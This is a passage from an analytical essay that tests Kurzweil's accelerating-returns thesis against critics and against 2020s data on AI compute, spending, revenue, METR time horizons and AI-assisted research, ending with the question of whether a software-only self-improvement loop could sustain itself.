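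Modis thinks that growth must eventually level off even if new technologies keep replacing old ones. Italian railways grew in three waves, and chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases over three centuries. In both cases, each wave or phase followed an S-curve, and together they formed a larger S-curve. In his model, the component curves are largest and longest in the middle of the larger curve and become smaller and shorter towards its end.

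Modis and Kurzweil therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same observation. Kurzweil says that the time between major technological changes halves every decade, which he sees as acceleration. Modis regards shorter product lives as a sign that a technology is nearly exhausted. If new models come out three times as often as before, his table suggests that about 87 percent of the possible growth has already happened. Measuring how much each new technology adds would test the two views, since the gains should shrink only if Modis is right.

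Release dates alone are a poor guide to how close a technology is to exhaustion. Modis used them to estimate that Microsoft's Windows was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted, because Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor and the next two versions each lasted only a little over half as long. But Windows 10 later went six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

Kurzweil and Modis also disagree about data that Modis assembled. He collected 302 milestones in the history of the universe from various lists and grouped them into 28, ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil used them for a central chart in his 2005 book. An exponential fitted to the milestones predicts further ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, which didn't happen. An S-curve puts the next milestone in 2033. But Modis admits that he guessed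 some of the dates, and that people may favor recent milestones because they remember them better.

### Moore's law after 2019

In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over, and named carbon nanotubes, optical computing and DNA computing among the candidates.

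Moore's law lasted longer than he expected, at least by the number of transistors on the largest chips. That number rose from 42 million in 2000 to 114 billion in 2022, which is a little over eleven doublings, or about one every 23 months. Thorstad nevertheless reports that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it has ended already. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips harder to cool.

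Kurzweil was partly right about three-dimensional chips. Flash memory manufacturers now stack storage cells in hundreds of layers and place memory chips on top of one another. But processors are still mostly flat, and none of the more exotic candidates has replaced silicon. By Kurzweil's own figures, the doubling time for calculations per dollar has lengthened from a year to sixteen months. Computing has avoided the sudden stop that a simple S-curve objection might suggest, but no new technology has restored the old pace, let alone produced the acceleration his law predicts.

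### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published an article called *The Singularity Isn't Near*, and Kurzweil replied a week later. Allen and Greaves accepted that computers were improving quickly but thought that human-level AI would also need software based on a deep understanding of the human mind. In passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they wrote that science doesn't produce such understanding exponentially. They argued that scientific progress depends on slow laboratory work and unpredictable insights, and that a new theory sometimes forces researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled.

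They also argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the harder further progress gets, because their knowledge has to become more specialised and their theories more complicated. They called this effect the "complexity brake". In the growth equation, this means that research productivity falls as knowledge increases, so β is above zero.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes two approaches Allen considered that might not require a full understanding of the brain. Engineers might copy a brain from detailed scans, but they would still need to know how each part behaves. Or they might build an equivalent from scratch, but he saw no sign that AI research was close to this or improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects that he gives no measure of how fast brain science or AI was progressing, or of how far either had to go. Without those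 measures, we can't infer from slow progress whether researchers will succeed by 2045.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complains that Allen appears not to have read the book whose title he parodies. Allen's article cites only the 2001 essay and doesn't answer the book's arguments. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't address the complexity brake.

Kurzweil gives a more relevant reply in his 2001 essay. He recalls that when the project to read the human genome began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speeds then possible. Sequencing became so much faster that the project finished slightly ahead of schedule. He expects brain scanning to improve in the same way, until researchers can copy the brain's design.

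The comparison with genome sequencing supports Kurzweil on scanning but not on understanding. Reading the genome meant collecting data, which faster machines could do, but Allen and Greaves were concerned with working out what the data mean. New drugs became more expensive to develop even as sequencing became much cheaper, which suggests that collecting data faster doesn't remove the difficulty of interpreting it.

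Developers built today's AI systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without needing a detailed theory of the brain or a copy of one. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong about what the software would require, and Kurzweil's preferred method wasn't the one that worked. The episode supports his more general claim that people can get around an obstacle by changing their approach. But the new approach also used far more computing power and money, so the episode doesn't show that complexity has stopped slowing research.

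### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far exceed human intelligence. His main objection applies to any long exponential forecast. The forecaster needs evidence of fast growth now and a reason to think it will continue through many further multiplications. For example, a 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

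He gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Like Bloom and colleagues, he thinks good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A better angler will catch more, but the pond still empties, so he thinks using AI systems as researchers would not remove the problem.

Growth can also run into a bottleneck. Suppose that designing and testing a new chip takes ten months, and that better software makes nine months of the work a hundred times faster. If the other month is manufacturing that nobody can speed up, the whole job still takes about 33 days. That is about nine times faster than before, and even infinitely fast software couldn't make it more than ten times faster.

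His most distinctive argument is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance improved by roughly constant amounts. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he expects few readers to believe.

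Thorstad invites opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. The length of the tasks AI models can complete, as measured by METR, is now a serious candidate. It doesn't settle the matter, because a model that can do a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, but task length matters a great deal in practice. Thorstad's claim that exponential growth in computing power brings at best linear gains is therefore much harder to defend than it was in 2024.

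He also treats rapid, sustained growth as an extraordinary claim, but history gives some reason to disagree. In a comment on CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population growth rose from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 percent. Christiano accepts that growth must eventually slow, but asks whether we have already reached the limits or whether it could first reach 10 or even 100 percent a year.

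Bottlenecks can also be temporary, since money tends to go to whatever is limiting progress. When clock speeds stalled in 2004, chipmakers put more processors on each chip. Thorstad allows for this kind of solution but expects growth to slow while people look for it. That seems right, but how much the slowdown matters depends on the forecast. A five-year delay would hardly show on a chart covering a century, but it would make Kurzweil's original, very compressed schedule for 2045 unachievable.

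### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

Even if there is always another technology to invest in, spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Suppose an industry spends 1 percent of the world's output on a technology, and its spending grows by 30 percent a year while output grows by 3 percent. The industry's share of output is then multiplied by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. It reaches 10 percent after about ten years, and after about twenty the industry would need everything the world produces.

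In general, if spending grows at a rate g and output at a rate y, the share rises from s₀ to s₁ in

t = ln(s₁/s₀) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + y))

years. With output growing by 3 percent a year, this gives:

| Yearly growth in spending | Time for the share to rise tenfold | Time to go from 0.01% to 10% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 years | 105 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 30 years |
| 100% | 3.5 years | 10 years |

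A small industry can keep increasing its research budget steadily for a long time. Chip research effort rose by about 7 percent a year, and because pay also rose, its cost grew by perhaps 10 percent a year, as in the first row. A boom that doubles spending every year reaches the same limit in a decade. The limit therefore matters most to forecasts that rely on very fast growth in investment. People in the rest of the economy will usually object to giving up their share long before spending reaches 100 percent of the economy.

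When the share stops rising, progress continues but slows a great deal. If research spending then grows by 3 percent a year, in line with the economy, and researchers' pay grows by 2 percent, research effort grows by only 1 percent. With β at 0.2, the technology's growth would gradually fall from 35 percent a year to 5 percent, and its doubling time would lengthen from two years to about fourteen.

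The rising cost of chip factories puts pressure on budgets. Thorstad notes that a new plant now costs billions of dollars and that manufacturers find it increasingly difficult to meet their targets by spending more. In March 2025 the chipmaker TSMC put its planned investment in Arizona at $165 billion for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, or up to about $27 billion per factory. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a plant doubles every four years. At that rate, a factory that costs $25 billion today would cost $800 billion in twenty years.

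An expensive factory can still make cheap chips. If a plant costs twice as much as its predecessor but produces four times as many transistors, the investment per transistor falls by half. The industry can afford rising costs as long as customers buy enough of the extra output. But fewer companies can raise the money for each new generation of plants, and a mistake by one of those companies does more damage.

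The limit would move if the technology made the whole economy grow faster. If output also grew by 30 percent a year, the industry's share wouldn't rise. In Hanson's model, economic growth normally depends on how much people are willing to save, but it could become very fast if technology created enough profitable uses for almost all capital. The world's wealth would then limit investment.

Hanson thinks a single technology is unlikely to bring this about, because it would have to raise the return on even the worst project that anyone funds. Most production needs many inputs, so improving one often achieves little. If generating electricity became almost free, for example, consumers would still pay for its delivery, which he says makes up most of the price. In 1998 he pointed out that computers were getting cheaper much faster than firms could train people who understood both computers and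 the work they were used for. AI could ease that shortage by doing skilled work itself, but building power lines and factories and getting permits would still take time.

Hanson thought that all technologies together might eventually produce such fast growth. He estimated the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, adjusted for the benefits that investors don't capture. This share rose from 13 percent in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995, and on the same trend it would approach 100 percent around 2150. His figures for the eighteenth century are very rough, and the 2150 date comes from extending a trend, so it has the same weakness as Kurzweil's date of 2045. It is still a useful contrast because it puts the transition about a century later.

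### When investors lose interest

Spending can fall long before it reaches any economic limit. In the feedback equation, research effort rises with the level of the technology, so it never drops while the technology improves. Real investors also care whether the technology improves as fast as they were led to expect. If they expected 35 percent a year and get 10 percent, they may stop investing even though the technology is better than ever.

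AI research has lost support more than once. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that the field had achieved far less than its supporters had promised, and most British funding for it soon ended. In the late 1980s, businesses lost interest in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed.

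Progress slowed in the affected fields but didn't stop everywhere. AI survived its funding cuts partly because banks, offices and households kept buying ordinary computers. Those sales kept driving prices down, which made new approaches possible. Deep Blue won at chess about a decade after the second collapse. Neural networks, which had lost most of their funding after 1969, eventually recovered because computers had become cheaper.

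Modis's chart shows nuclear power passing 1 percent of the world's energy supply in the mid-1970s and then growing faster than coal, oil or gas had at the same stage. Public opposition then slowed its growth sharply. Modis suspects that the rapid growth provoked the opposition, perhaps by contributing to accidents, and he describes society as regulating trends that threaten to grow out of control. He offers little evidence for such a general mechanism, but the example does show that a successful technology can attract opposition as well as investment.

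A funding collapse does the most damage when a technology depends on a few large backers. Spaceflight after Apollo, for example, had almost no customers except governments. Computing had millions of buyers with different needs, so a loss of interest in one use could have little effect on the rest of the market. If a boom moves much of the industry's spending into a single use, the industry loses some of that protection.

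## How much of AI's recent progress comes from rising investment?

Since 2020, AI developers have increased the training compute of their leading language models, meaning the number of calculations used to train them, about fivefold every year. The total increase is about 10,000-fold, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Chip research effort took more than forty years to grow 18-fold, so if rising investment drives exponential progress anywhere, we should be able to see it in AI.

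### Spending, cheaper chips and longer training

A company can get more training compute by spending more or by getting more calculations for each dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, rising spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth and cheaper calculations for the rest.

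The price-performance trend that Kurzweil extends therefore accounts for the smaller part of AI's recent progress. The trend has also been uneven. AI chips' performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled once buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

In a separate analysis of models released since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth by what companies did to achieve it:

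| | Yearly increase | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

Longer training is mostly another form of spending, since a run that lasts twice as long uses its chips for twice as long. But runs can't keep getting longer forever, because a company that starts today has to use today's chips and methods, while a rival that starts later gets better ones. Suppose these improvements make each month of training 4.5 times as productive for every year the start is delayed. For a run that must finish by a fixed date, the best length is then 1/ln(4.5) years, or about eight months. Epoch AI used a more detailed model of this trade-off and warns that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Fivefold growth would then fall to about 3.3-fold unless companies bought even more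 chips.

Companies also need computing power for experiments to find out which methods work. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that OpenAI's total computing power for research, including experiments and training, grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. In one calculation, they assume that training runs use only a tenth of that computing power. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its computing power.

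A company that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments. Epoch AI checked this using documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs, but Z.ai did not.

### What the time horizon measures

METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates these horizons from more than a hundred software tasks.

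*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports that time horizons reach up to 27 hours and now double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. Between 2019 and 2025, they doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

Progress has sped up on other measures too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests, and Epoch AI found that its best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but it found no acceleration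 on a fourth. Two straight lines fitted the three measures best overall, but several curves did about as well on individual measures. Like Kurzweil's chart of computing, the data show that progress sped up but not whether it will keep speeding up.

Besides the usual problem of units, the time horizon is hard to measure at the top of the range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) discusses a model whose estimated horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. At the current pace, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year.

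In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measure is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. He also points out that METR's tasks differ from real work in ways METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

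Witkin's objections matter more for the level of the time horizon than for its growth. If METR's human testers took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. The more serious worry is that AI may be improving faster on tasks that a computer can score than on other work, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success.

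METR's latest update therefore includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside companies help to show how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

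| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a simple curve to each column gives a 50 percent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is only a twelfth of METR's highest figure, but the increase since March still implies a very fast doubling time of about five months.

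Reliability seems to be improving more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predicted. In the rough curves above, this length also rose slowly, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, although each curve is based on only two points, which is very little evidence. Agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks, but people still can't rely on them for short ones.

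### Computing power and better methods

Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data also cut the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of about three each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a similar factor of 3.5 from time horizons, but their range is about 2 to 37.

Economists call the combined effect of more calculations and better methods effective compute. Using the threefold estimate, its growth breaks down like this:

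| | Yearly increase | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on training | 3.5-fold | 45% |
| More calculations per dollar | 1.49-fold | 15% |
| Better methods and data | 3-fold | 40% |
| Effective compute | 16-fold | 100% |

The table makes better methods look independent of spending, but researchers find them by running experiments. Whitfill and colleagues built a model that includes this connection. Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute, A the efficiency of the methods and E the computing power for experiments. Their two assumptions are

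Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second is the economists' equation for research, with experimental compute in place of researchers. As before, β stands for rising difficulty and λ for duplicated work.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the efficiency of methods eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so efficiency should grow almost as fast as experimental compute. They also estimate that the time horizon rises in proportion to effective compute raised to the power of 0.45. If all research compute grows together, the growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

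One test of the link between compute and time horizons compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so most of the difference in their time horizons should come from compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about a 10,000-fold range of compute, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on two trends that happened to rise over the same years.

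The evidence that experimental compute produces better methods is weaker, because the model assumes it. If experimental compute grew fivefold a year, the model would predict that methods become 4.6 times as efficient each year, faster than the estimates of 3 and 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues also describe a version that gives researchers two thirds of the weight and experiments one third. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, that version predicts only about a 2.2-fold gain a year. The truth could easily lie between the two.

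These figures give a rough estimate of how much progress comes from investment. If better methods would have arrived without extra spending, rising training budgets account for about 45 percent of the growth in effective compute. If better methods come entirely from more computing power for experiments, and spending accounts for the same share of that increase as it does for training, investment accounts for about three quarters of the growth. Hiring more researchers is also investment, so 45 percent is probably too low.

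This estimate describes the long-run trend and doesn't explain the recent acceleration. Training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020, but the doubling time of the time horizon has fallen by almost half. If the time horizon scales with effective compute to the power of 0.45, effective compute must grow about 160-fold a year for the time horizon to grow tenfold a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 32.

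Methods may have improved much faster, but reasoning models may also have changed the relationship between compute and time horizons. Reasoning models use far more computing power while answering, which doesn't count as training compute. Developers also devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, which can bring rapid gains while that share is still small. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate, so some of the acceleration may be temporary.

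### What happens if spending slows?

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate the effect of a slowdown in spending. They took OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, which the news site The Information had reported, and assumed that calculations per dollar would keep improving at their past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its past pace until 2028 and more slowly after that.

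If compute kept growing at its old rate, AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. A model that completes month-long tasks 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches them after more years of slow growth.

The delays could be even longer. The largest Llama and Qwen models did slightly worse than a straight line would predict, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

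In their model, if companies stopped increasing their budgets, compute would grow only because calculations got cheaper, by 49 percent a year instead of fivefold. Compute would then take about four times as long to double, and so would the time horizon, which would need more than two years instead of seven months. AI would still improve exponentially, but noticeably more slowly.

AI is already ahead of the dates in these forecasts, which start from a seven-month doubling time. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours by September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The forecasts are still useful for estimating how much progress depends on spending.

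### Does each gain cost more than the last?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI's steady gains have required exponentially rising costs. Whitfill and colleagues' exponent implies that doubling the time horizon through compute alone takes 4.6 times as much compute, and multiplying it by ten takes nearly 160 times as much. On this view, a chart of AI progress can show a smooth upward line even though each further step is far more expensive than the one before.

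The cost of reaching any particular level of ability falls quickly. With efficiency tripling and calculations per dollar rising 49 percent each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $22 million next year and $5 million the year after. Users can therefore soon get a model as good as today's best for very little. But this doesn't help forecast the best models, because the companies that build them have to pay before the price falls.

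A better reply is that the gains may be worth their cost. An agent that can work for a week without help may be worth many times as much as one that can work for an hour, because nobody has to supervise it or put its pieces of work together. Companies can afford exponentially rising costs if their revenue rises just as fast.

The revenue of leading AI companies has so far grown roughly as fast as training costs, or faster. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that these companies' combined revenue, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. As Todd notes, more revenue also means more money for computing power. This is the investment loop Kurzweil described, and it is easier to see in AI than in most of the technologies he wrote about.

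### How long can spending keep growing?

Todd's figures reflect a change in the mix of companies as well as growing demand. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. That effect ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total, and growth then depends on whether Anthropic can keep up its pace.

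Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to the securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. Revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, down from 144 percent the quarter before. Growth of 47 percent a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, which is more than enough to pay for training costs that rise 3.5-fold a year.

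Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue, so customers are paying nearly all of its running costs. But its plans depend on much more growth. The filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If growth falters, Anthropic will be committed to buying far more computing power than it can afford.

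The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. If training compute for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, training them will take twice as large a share of the world's AI computing power each year. A company that used 1 percent of that power to train a single model would need all of it less than seven years later.

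Electricity is another constraint. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, which is growth of only about 15 percent a year. More efficient chips will do more computation with each unit of electricity, but efficiency would have to improve enormously to support fivefold growth in computation. The agency blames slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment for limiting growth.

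These shortages are more likely to slow growth than to stop it. Companies can build a one-gigawatt data centre in about two years. A gigawatt is roughly the demand of a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre today has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That increase is much slower than fivefold a year, although developers could train a model across several sites.

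Demand also depends on how much customers can do with AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws on Fort and colleagues' finding that research still produces plenty of ideas, but that firms grow more slowly for other reasons. If so, millions of AI researchers might add little to economic growth while new methods spread slowly between firms and successful firms struggle to expand. AI companies could still earn a great deal by doing existing work more cheaply. But spending on AI can't outgrow the economy for long. At 3.5-fold growth a year, its share of output would rise tenfold in less than two years.

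### When AI does the research

Kurzweil's model counts spending on computers as research effort, an assumption that is becoming more realistic now that AI does some of the research. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at customer prices, up 62 percent from September. That would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day.

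The best evidence that AI already speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. During an 11-week investigation, METR had access to internal test scores, computing budgets and staff interviews. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

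Methods must therefore have improved much more than twice as fast as before. If compute accounted for 60 percent of the earlier pace and didn't accelerate, methods would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The acceleration is easier to establish than its cause, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

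Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, concluded that a similar survey provided little evidence, partly because few people had answered and partly because earlier research had shown that accurate answers are hard to get.

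OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. If staff have two thirds of the weight in research input and computing power has one third, losing 40 percent of the staff would cut a team's research input by 29 percent. Researchers who would accept that trade value the agents as much as a 41 percent increase in research input, while the answer about computing power implies an increase of only about 12 percent. Both are large benefits for a new tool, but far below twelvefold. Researchers may be reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically, which would make the agents look less valuable than they are.

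### Can the loop run without more computing power?

Some researchers expect AI to keep accelerating its own progress even if companies stop buying chips. As methods become more efficient, the same chips can run more AI systems that do research, and these systems then find still better methods. This scenario, called a software-only singularity, would make the investment loop unnecessary, at least for a while.

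Whether growth would run away again depends on how strongly progress adds to research effort compared with how fast research gets harder. With λ/β at 0.95, each doubling in the efficiency of methods requires about 2.07 times as much research input to keep up the pace. If AI systems could do all the research themselves, the doubling would supply twice as much input, just short of what is needed. A slightly higher estimate of λ/β would imply runaway growth, and nobody has measured the ratio precisely enough to tell which is right.

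The calculation changes if researchers also need computing power for experiments. An AI researcher can think of a new training method in seconds, but testing it may take thousands of chips for weeks. With two thirds of the weight on researchers and one third on experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input only 1.59-fold. Progress would then slow unless companies kept adding computing power. For the loop to sustain itself without more chips, λ/β would have to be at least 1.5.

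In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, experiments are the only input, so extra AI researchers don't help. They chose this assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out a software-only singularity from the start. METR's findings at Anthropic count against such a strict limit, because progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

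AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment by choosing better ones, testing ideas on smaller models or stopping failing runs early. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments. It isn't confident in this, because its view changed several times as it received more information.

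thezvi notes that a naive extension of the trend would have AI fully automating its own research in less than a year. OpenAI's data suggest that the last parts could take longer. Its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them. As in Thorstad's example of chip design, the work that AI can't speed up would limit the pace of the whole.

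A single large increase in research effort could also double the pace of progress, but the speedup would fade if β is above zero. METR's estimate covers about one year, which is too short to distinguish a temporary burst from a self-reinforcing loop. If the loop is strong enough, the pace should keep rising even while computing power grows at a constant rate.
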